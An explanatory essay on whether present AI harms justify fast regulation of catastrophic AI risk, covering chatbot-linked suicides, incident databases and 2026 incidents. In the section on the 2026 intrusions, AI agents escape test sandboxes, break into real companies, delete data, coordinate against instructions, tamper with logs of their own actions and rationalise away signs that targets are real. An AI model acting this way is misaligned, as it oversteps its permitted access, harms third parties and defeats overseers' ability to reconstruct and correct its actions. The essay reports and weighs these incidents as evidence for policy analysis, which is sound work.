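# Do urgent present harms justify fast regulation of speculative catastrophic risks from AI?

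## What exactly is being argued?

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of the debate has been about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the disasters they might one day cause. Some people who want laws to prevent those disasters argue that legislatures should move fast because AI is already hurting people and lives are at stake. Others accept that AI is causing harm now but doubt that the disasters will happen, or accept both claims but doubt that a fast law would help.

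The dispute reached the White House in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing the risks needed time to catch up with the models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. Two days later President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu (2026) found the same suspicion among Trump's Silicon Valley allies in *I am the Hoax Buster*. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had been calling the alarm the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

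The two sides have since moved a little closer, though whether to pass binding law is still unsettled. That same September, the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk, signed an accord with Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). By November, Trump was telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

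### The argument, line by line

Written out, the case for speed looks like this:

1. AI is already harming people.
2. AI may cause a catastrophe.
3. Acting against that catastrophe can be expected to save many lives.
4. Time is short.
5. Therefore lawmakers should regulate quickly.

Advocates rarely state the argument this explicitly. An opinion piece that Common Dreams ran in September 2026, for example, goes straight from the summer's hacking incidents to human extinction, and then to a Congress that had gone home to campaign. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs three arguments from the opposite camp as numbered premises, without attributing a whole argument to any of the people it quotes. The argument for speed needs the same care, because its five lines come from different people, none of whom has to hold them all.

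*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports the opening line. This scientific review, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that some risks are "already materialising, with documented harms", while others are less certain but could be severe. Amodei clearly supports the next three lines. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thinks that one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

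That last belief matters more than it may seem to. *Expected lives saved* means the number of lives at stake multiplied by how much a measure lowers the probability of losing them. If a law leaves the probability where it was, the product is zero, however many lives stand on the other side of the multiplication sign. So the third line does not follow from the second. It needs the further claim that people can change the odds, which is where Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, begins: he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. (It also needs deaths. A botnet that costs hundreds of billions of dollars is a catastrophe, but somebody still has to explain how it kills people.)

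Separating the lines also shows what the critics are attacking. Critics who say "hoax" deny the second line but don't address the first. The worry about China, which Trump shares with people who take the danger more seriously, is an objection to the conclusion. A person can think the catastrophe possible and still believe that preventing it would mean giving up too much. In AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts that AI needs "some guardrails" but warns against losing the American lead.

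### Two inferences

The argument contains two separate inferences. One goes from present harm to future catastrophe, the other from large stakes to speed.

Some present harms are evidence of catastrophic risk and others are close to irrelevant to it, so they have to be assessed case by case. When criminals use AI to produce scams and blackmail material, the system is doing what its user wants, so these crimes seem to be weak evidence about whether an AI system could escape its operators. An AI agent that breaks into a company against its developer's wishes is stronger evidence, because that harm and the feared disaster would have a similar cause.

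A different claim is that present harms might help *cause* a later catastrophe. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that today's problems affect how vulnerable society will be to the dangers of more advanced systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines one possible route, the way existing AI shifts power between states, multinational technology companies and the public. On this view, a government could have reason to fix present problems to help prevent a catastrophe, even if those problems were no evidence of how likely one is.

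The urgency of a present harm does not by itself justify quick regulation of a speculative risk. If a chatbot is harming teenagers this year, that is a reason to quickly pass a law about chatbots and teenagers, but it is a reason to quickly pass one about runaway AI agents only once someone has shown how the two problems are connected.

The inference from large stakes to speed is weak for a different reason. Large stakes are a reason to take a problem seriously, but they give lawmakers little guidance on when to legislate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Large stakes make both mistakes worse. For example, a botched law against a catastrophe may use up the one chance to prevent it, which is a far greater loss than a botched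 law against a small nuisance.

By his account, Amodei was working on AI's risks as early as 2016. Yet he thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI development made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He saw the stakes as high in both 2023 and 2026, but by 2026 he saw more use for the extra time. Readers may doubt his account because Anthropic was building and selling models throughout, but it is still true that high stakes alone don't show that a pause would be useful.

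Even if time is short, it does not follow that a law is the best response. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. If legislatures are that slow and the danger is that close, a law may arrive after the disaster, which is a reason to consider something other than a law. Amodei partly agrees. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in the Indian Express, quotes him as saying that passing laws takes time, so companies should set voluntary standards in parallel.

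Either inference can fail while the other stands. Amodei's case barely uses demonstrated harm. His main example is an incident that, as he says, hurt no one, so refuting the step from fraud to catastrophe would not weaken his argument. People can also fear catastrophe without supporting fast regulation. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development *if it ever becomes necessary*, leaving the decision about whether to slow it for later.

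The conclusion is also vague. "Regulate quickly" could mean a duty to report accidents or the permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Evidence that easily justifies a reporting duty may be far too weak to justify a ban.

### A scale of evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "risk" for claims that rest on different kinds of evidence. Marking three points on a scale helps distinguish them.

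A *demonstrated harm* is damage that has already happened and that someone can trace, at least in part, to an AI system. Examples include scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. A harm can be demonstrated without being well measured. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation that these harms occur, but only limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

A *warning sign* is an observed event that does little damage itself but may show that a larger disaster is possible. The standard example is now an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled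 even Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, and that OpenAI paused its own model training. The incident did minor damage but may be very important as evidence. Amodei infers that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage. The incident therefore belongs at two points on the scale, as a minor harm and as possible evidence of catastrophic risk, and a tally of harms would miss most of what alarmed people about it.

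*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that American regulators of nuclear power and transport require reports of malfunctions and precursors to accidents even when nobody was harmed, and that they have clear criteria for what must be reported. But nuclear engineers have a tested account of how a small failure grows into a large one. No such account exists for AI, so interpreting its warning signs takes more guesswork.

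The research literature uses a related term, "warning shot", more broadly. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) it means a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", so a warning shot may itself kill people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists candidates that range from a small-scale disaster to an AI that tries something its makers did not intend and fails. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks such events should worry people a great deal and would rather they came early, while they are easier to contain and there is time to learn from them. He also notes that warning shots may become rarer as systems become more capable, even if no one has made them safer, so a year without one is ambiguous evidence of safety.

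A *speculative catastrophic risk* is a possible disaster on a very large scale that has not occurred, so estimates of its likelihood rest on argument, extrapolation or expert judgement. "Speculative" describes the basis for these estimates, which may be high or low. People often confuse a speculative risk with an unlikely one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, has called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", but these are separate objections. If the claim is speculative, it is hard to be confident that it is very unlikely.

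"Catastrophic" is also used loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using it interchangeably with "extreme" and "existential", and they propose reserving "existential" for human extinction. "Catastrophic" is broader, covering both extinction and disasters that most of humanity would survive.

### Near is not the same as known

Many people describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term risks. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four distinctions that this one combines: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. "Near-term" usually meant present-day systems, immediate effects and fairly well understood problems all at once, and "long-term" meant the opposite of each.

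The bundles were a tolerable shorthand as long as the frightening scenarios seemed decades away. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody can work on now because nobody has ever set foot there. His comparison treats the danger as both distant and poorly understood. Amodei's botnet is speculative but near, since nothing like it has ever happened, yet his window of six to twelve months runs from March to September 2027. A close date makes the danger more pressing if it is real and makes the forecast easier to check, but it adds no evidence that the danger is real.

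The confusion also runs the other way. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount that the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other scholars replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. They were right about Bostrom, but a survey like Etzioni's would be relevant to the argument for *fast* regulation, because the fourth line of that argument includes a claim about dates.

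### Who holds what

Four positions account for most of the debate.

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru accepts that AI is hurting people now, but she would reject using those harms to justify fast regulation of speculative catastrophic risks. She regards talk of extinction as a diversion that comes from the same people who invest heavily in AI companies.

One position puts preventing catastrophe first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that AI companies themselves see a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence, and he compared their course to Russian roulette. His reasoning doesn't depend on present harms. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for the same priority on the legal ground that states have an international obligation to regulate AI as a precaution.

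Some argue for addressing present harms and catastrophic risks together. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas want the two camps to agree on particular policies without first agreeing on why, much as people with different moral theories can support the same law. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

Another position is that neither everyday harms nor existential risks justify new AI rules without more evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against" regulating AI now for existential risks because regulation would hold up a technology with extraordinary benefits. He is discussing only existential risks there, but the full position requires the same proof before new rules on everyday harms. It differs from Trump's position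 in September, when he called the danger a hoax, because people who ask for more evidence can still say what would change their minds.

### A short timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter that asks AI developers for a six-month pause on training their most powerful systems.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
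- September 2025: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter bill SB 1047 a year earlier, signs a law that makes large developers publish their safety protocols, a step that the Bulgarian outlet Darik News later noted in relaying a Reuters report.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, and a week later employees of the leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
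- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Trump calls the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.
- December 2026: Sanders tells the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency, a month before Democrats take control of Congress.

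## What harm has AI been shown to cause, and is it evidence of worse to come?

The argument for fast regulation starts with the claim that AI is already harming people, and some of that harm is beyond dispute. In early 2024 Hong Kong police reported that a finance worker had paid out about HK$200 million, roughly US$25 million, after a video call on which the worker's colleagues were deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that the money was its own. The worker would not have paid without the AI deception. Still, this is a single case, and without the systematic data that Bengio and colleagues found lacking, nobody knows how many similar cases there are.

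The harm from fraud is financial, but advocates of fast regulation say that lives are at stake now. The cases that best support this claim are deaths that families blame on chatbots, and the two sides dispute the AI's role in those deaths.

### Deaths and delusions

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide after becoming infatuated with a character on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company in 2024, and it denied her allegations. The best-known case against OpenAI followed a year later and concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who started using ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it and then died by suicide. In transcripts that his family released, the chatbot told him that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "still your friend". According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*,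 OpenAI replied that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. The company attributed any harm to his "misuse" of the product, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Several people have tried to count such cases, and each count covers something different. Futurism's *Quadruple It*, an early tally of press reports, found nine deaths tied to ChatGPT. Seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California on a single day in November 2025. Four of those cases concerned suicides, and others concerned delusions and breakdowns that people survived, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. The largest number comes from Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first wrongful-death suits against generative AI companies. Hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides,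 delusions or dependency have contacted her, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). Because these people chose to contact her, their number mostly reflects how well known she is for suing chatbot companies. The three counts also overlap, so adding them together would count some deaths twice.

Even a perfect count of deaths linked to chatbots would need something to compare it with. Futurism reported a physician's remark that ChatGPT was linked to four times as many deaths as Panera's Charged Lemonade, a caffeinated drink. Far more people use ChatGPT than ever bought the lemonade, so the comparison doesn't show which is more dangerous to a given customer. Some ChatGPT users would have died by suicide anyway, and a raw count can't separate those deaths from the ones a chatbot helped cause.

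The evidence in individual cases can be much better than this, because a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript. Lawyers can usually prove what ChatGPT wrote, but they struggle to prove what the person would have done without it. A lonely or desperate teenager may turn to a chatbot because of the despair, and then heavy use and suicide go together even if the chatbot made no difference. Still, a demonstrated harm only has to be traceable in part to an AI system, and the strongest cases probably meet that standard. If a chatbot validated a boy's suicidal thoughts for months, as the Raines allege, it would be surprising if that had no effect. Some complaints are weaker. One man is suing OpenAI on the ground that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had charged her and then dropped the case for lack of evidence.

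Allegations can also come to be reported as fact when they are repeated. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his suicide. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) attributes to the family the claim that police found no mental illness or family conflict and named long philosophical conversations with an AI as a contributing factor. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) states as fact that police found no family or emotional cause, without attributing the claim to the family. The finding may well be accurate, and if it is, this is one of the stronger cases.

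State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general did so in June 2026, alleging that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight more states, from both parties, filed their own, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. No court has established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI says it has introduced age-specific protections and will keep improving them, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports.

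Eight attorneys general carry more authority than eight private plaintiffs, but they haven't identified any additional deaths. Much of their case rests on consumer protection law, under which a state can win by showing that a company made misleading claims about its product. A verdict on that ground would establish that OpenAI misdescribed ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT contributed to any particular death.

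### What incident databases count

Two public databases collect AI incidents, and people who want a total naturally turn to them. Neither can provide one.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news coverage, with machine-written summaries. On 6 November 2025 it logged the OECD's *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025). Four days later it added the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), which appears to draw on the same wave of lawsuits. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* (2026), dated 1 January, describes a general trend rather than a particular event. Counting these entries would give three incidents but not the number of people involved. The monitor also classifies the suits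 as cases in which AI use "directly led to" harm, which the plaintiffs still have to prove.

Editors at the AI Incident Database are more cautious and write "allegedly" and "reportedly" into their headlines. They also group press reports of the same event under one entry, which avoids some of the double counting. But the database counts very different entries equally. The Habib case, in which a child died, counts as one incident. So does a test with no victim, in which outside testers found that a small firm's companion chatbots would encourage suicide and violence.

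The databases are useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur, but they can't show lawmakers how much harm occurs or how fast it is growing. They include only cases that reached the press, so they can't give a total, and they lack the number of users or conversations needed to calculate a rate. Deaths are most likely to reach the press when a family finds the chat logs, suspects the chatbot and hires a lawyer, all of which became more common once the first suits made headlines. Entries can therefore multiply while the danger per user stays flat or falls.

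### The intrusions of 2026

The summer's break-ins produced a different kind of record, because the companies whose models did the damage had kept the transcripts.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They found far more rogue agents than the one or two that people had imagined. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that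 around 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

The damage was modest. The agents took internal credentials, but Hugging Face said at the time that it had seen no tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The agents' conduct worried the investigators. Agents tried to interfere with the records of their own actions, and although they mostly failed, later agents might succeed and leave people unable to reconstruct what had happened. The investigators also used an OpenAI model to help read thousands of pages of transcripts, and Platformer quotes them as saying they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

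Anthropic then searched its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth, from January. In each, the company had told a version of its model Claude to break into a fictional target and had said that there was no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four models were involved, and they did different things:

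- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records. It did this in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and then used what it obtained to enter a security firm's database.
- An unnamed research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.
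- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outsider's machine and viewed one person's private information. It had first tried eight times to abandon its task, which had become impossible, as SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* recounts.

These losses are small by the standards of criminal hacking, but they are demonstrated harms, since nobody disputes that the models caused them.

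In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against what its developers intend, because Anthropic had told the models that everything around them was a simulation. By September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had withdrawn that interpretation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model readier to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from a real system. This suggests that Mythos 5 could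 recognise that a system was real, but tended not to when that would have meant giving up the task.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that Claude coordinated with other agents, concealed its actions or had any aim beyond the exercise. However, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

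Anthropic was evaluating its own models. It has a reason to understate their misconduct because it sells Claude, and a reason to overstate it because it campaigns for slower AI development and cites these incidents in support. The company has hired METR to investigate independently.

These counts are also incomplete. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and its first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed a case. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, and the company kept quiet about it until Reuters exposed it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The public mostly learns of such events when a company looks for them and decides to publish what it finds.

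### How much more likely?

The eight attorneys general also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. This demand responds to a fear of machines that nobody can control, whereas the rest of the complaint concerns teenagers harmed by a chatbot. Whether the harm to teenagers is evidence of that larger danger needs checking.

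There is a standard way to check it. Take two possible worlds. In one, catastrophic loss of control over AI is a real prospect, say at least a one-in-ten chance if developers carry on as they are. In the other the chance is negligible. Then ask how probable the observed event would be in each world. The ratio of the two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the event favours one world over the other:

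odds after the event = odds before × (probability of the event if the danger is real ÷ probability of the event if it is not)

An event that is equally likely whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change anyone's estimate of that risk, however terrible the event is.

Deaths involving chatbots are little evidence about whether AI could threaten humanity, because we would expect them either way. If a company trains a chatbot to be agreeable and engaging and offers it to hundreds of millions of people, some of them suicidal, the chatbot will sooner or later agree with someone it should have contradicted. The deaths are strong evidence that the product was unsafe for some of its users, which is the evidence needed to justify a law on chatbots.

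The ratio is perhaps slightly above one, because of what the lawsuits may show about OpenAI's conduct. The plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 allege that the company released its model GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative. If they prove it, they will have shown that a leading developer overrode its own safety staff under commercial pressure, and a developer that does this with one danger may do it with a larger one. That evidence would come from the company's emails, and it would be just as strong if, by luck, nobody had died.

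The intrusions are stronger evidence of worse to come, but misconfiguration explains part of them. A capable model that is told it is in a simulation, instructed to hack, and connected to the internet by mistake will quite probably hack something real whether or not worse is to come, so the initial intrusion is weak evidence. What the models did next is better evidence, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, and Mythos 5 explained away repeated signs that it was not in a simulation. Misconfiguration also doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. At OpenAI, the models got past the barrier themselves.

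The Hugging Face case has the highest ratio. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves, pursued a goal their operators did not want and tried to alter the evidence. People who fear loss of control had predicted roughly this behaviour. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher whose own theory comes up below, summarises the older idea of "instrumental convergence", which holds that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off. A sceptic can reply that any good problem-solver trained to maximise a score will cheat when cheating pays, and that cheating on a test is a long way from wanting power. That fair reply lowers the ratio, but the ratio stays above one because agents are harder to control in a world where large groups of them cheat together against instructions.

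Some of the evidence points towards safety. The research model stopped by itself, although it carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns of the episode. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. It also simulated the scenarios. In its copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. None of the eight regular models it tested attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a variant that researchers had deliberately trained to win by cheating did so in 38% of runs.

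That last result suggests that the behaviour comes partly from flawed training, which developers can find and repair. If catastrophe is unlikely, we would expect such repairs to work. But the percentages don't translate into rates of misconduct in ordinary use, because the models that misbehaved had written, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, and the automated examiner was trying to provoke them. Anthropic never found the root cause of the biased reasoning, and its tests before release had not revealed that misconduct this severe was possible.

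Two people can reason correctly from the same incident and end up further apart than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one puts the chance of living in the dangerous world at 1% and the other at 25%, and both judge the Hugging Face break-in three times as likely in that world as in the safe one. The first person's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a chance of about 3%, while the second person's chance rises to 50%. This is probably one reason why the same incident can strengthen Amodei's case for slowing down and leave the president's allies unmoved.

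Applying the factor again for every new incident would be a mistake. If the person who began at 1% applied a ratio of three for each of Anthropic's four cases, their estimate would rise to 45%. But the four cases came from one developer, with one outside partner and the same kind of faulty setup, so the first case already provided most of the evidence available from all four.

"Loss of control" covers more than one danger. Anthropic's incidents are fairly good evidence that agents may do great damage through recklessness, as in the botnet that Amodei fears. They are much weaker evidence that agents will set out to take power, since a system seeking power would have little reason to ask eight times to be let off its task. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to tamper with records are more troubling in that respect, but even those attempts were only meant to pass a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the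 outside investigators, nonetheless wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, so her alarm deserves weight. Her percentage is harder to use, because nobody knows whether the remaining steps would take a year or prove impossible.

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security intelligence company Recorded Future, takes the opposite view. It warns against inflated claims and blames how people managed the systems. This has some support, since Anthropic also believes that its own incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly sealed. But loss of control could come from ordinary carelessness about systems able to exploit it, just as it could from a machine with exotic motives. Human error is therefore a reassuring explanation only if future systems can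 be expected to be configured correctly, and in 2026 two of the most safety-conscious organizations that needed a sealed test environment failed to get one.

### Many small harms

Present harms might also help cause a catastrophe, as Stix and Maas suggested. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how this could happen by distinguishing decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system that escapes control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that interact and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

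Her main illustration is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. By then AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals have easy access to household devices, surveillance has eroded trust in government, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, citizens who no longer believe anything they are told refuse to cooperate, governments are too busy with domestic problems to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

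If this is right, the likelihood test is unsuitable for some present harms. A wave of deepfake fraud might have a likelihood ratio of one, and so be no evidence of whether a catastrophe is coming, but still raise the chance of one by making people distrust what they see and hear.

One of the two objections she considers is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before, so an accumulated breakdown may not be existential. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies and daily life worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but not that recovery would fail. It is an awkward example, since most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted did recover. Her thesis is more persuasive in the weaker form she also allows, in which harms accumulate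 into a catastrophe that humanity survives.

The other objection is that nobody can track so many small interacting effects, which would make the theory useless for managing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage, because it leads regulators to watch for compounding effects and tipping points. But she leaves locating those tipping points to later work and treats the early signs of approaching one as an open question, so a regulator who took her advice today would not know what readings should cause alarm.

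Kasirzadeh's scenario raises two more doubts. First, the final collapse is triggered by an attack on the power supply of three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the earlier erosion explains. Second, harms can strengthen a society as well as weaken it. After a fraud like the one at Arup, a company may start confirming large payments by a second channel, and lawsuits can push a developer to add protections for teenagers. Her own diagram allows for partial recoveries. Whether the damage outpaces the repair is a factual question, and the computer simulations she proposes would be a first step toward answering it.

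Kasirzadeh also says that only some social risks could contribute to a catastrophe, and her scenario relies on the ones that damage shared systems such as electricity, money and public trust. Mass fraud and intrusions into companies that other companies depend on could plausibly do that. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot is a grave harm to a family, but it doesn't weaken the power grid, and anyone who counts it towards an accumulating catastrophe has to name a shared system that it does weaken.

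## Does attention to catastrophe help or hinder action on present harms?

In the argument for fast regulation, concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe support each other. Some people who work on present harms think the two compete, and that talk of catastrophe is one reason the harms continue. If this distraction claim is right, citing chatbot deaths in support of a law against runaway AI may make it harder to protect other teenagers.

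In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from real harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They complain that when AI executives met President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023, the companies made "toothless" voluntary commitments in which they hinted at apocalyptic dangers and ignored the real ones. On this view, promises about a hypothetical disaster replace binding rules on products already on sale.

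Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make a more moderate case in *AI and the falling sky* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2024). They worry that extinction gets too much weight because it makes good headlines, and that this harms people who are already disadvantaged. One of their examples is a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on the patient's race or gender. They still want governments to take existential risk seriously, but alongside present harms, AI's benefits and other threats such as nuclear weapons.

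Attention to catastrophe can distract from present harms even when everyone acts in good faith, because money, attention and legislative time are limited. A congressional aide who spends a month on runaway agents, for example, has a month less for software that unfairly rejects tenants. Over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. That money also paid to train people who went on to work in AI labs, think tanks and the federal government. By 2023, one such donor network was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

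The weak point of the distraction claim is its assumption that resources for work on catastrophic risk come from work on present AI harms. They may come from somewhere else. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why anyone following the logic of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) would pay for anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If the donors would otherwise have bought nets, people at risk of malaria lose out, which is a serious complaint but doesn't show that work on present AI harms suffers.

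Hanna and Bender also treat the danger as a fantasy. Any time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted, but a real one may justify taking some time from other problems. So calling this attention a "distraction" partly assumes that the danger isn't real, which is the point in dispute. Hanna and Bender were writing before the Hugging Face break-in, which made it harder to dismiss AI systems that defy their operators as imaginary.

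### The "false choice"

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that concern about either kind of risk strengthens the case for regulating both. In their view, rules written for present harms give lawmakers a statute they can later amend to deal with more advanced systems, and fear of catastrophe brings in money, momentum and politicians who would not normally take much interest in privacy or discrimination. They also warn that political momentum for any serious law is unlikely if the people calling for one can't agree on why AI is dangerous.

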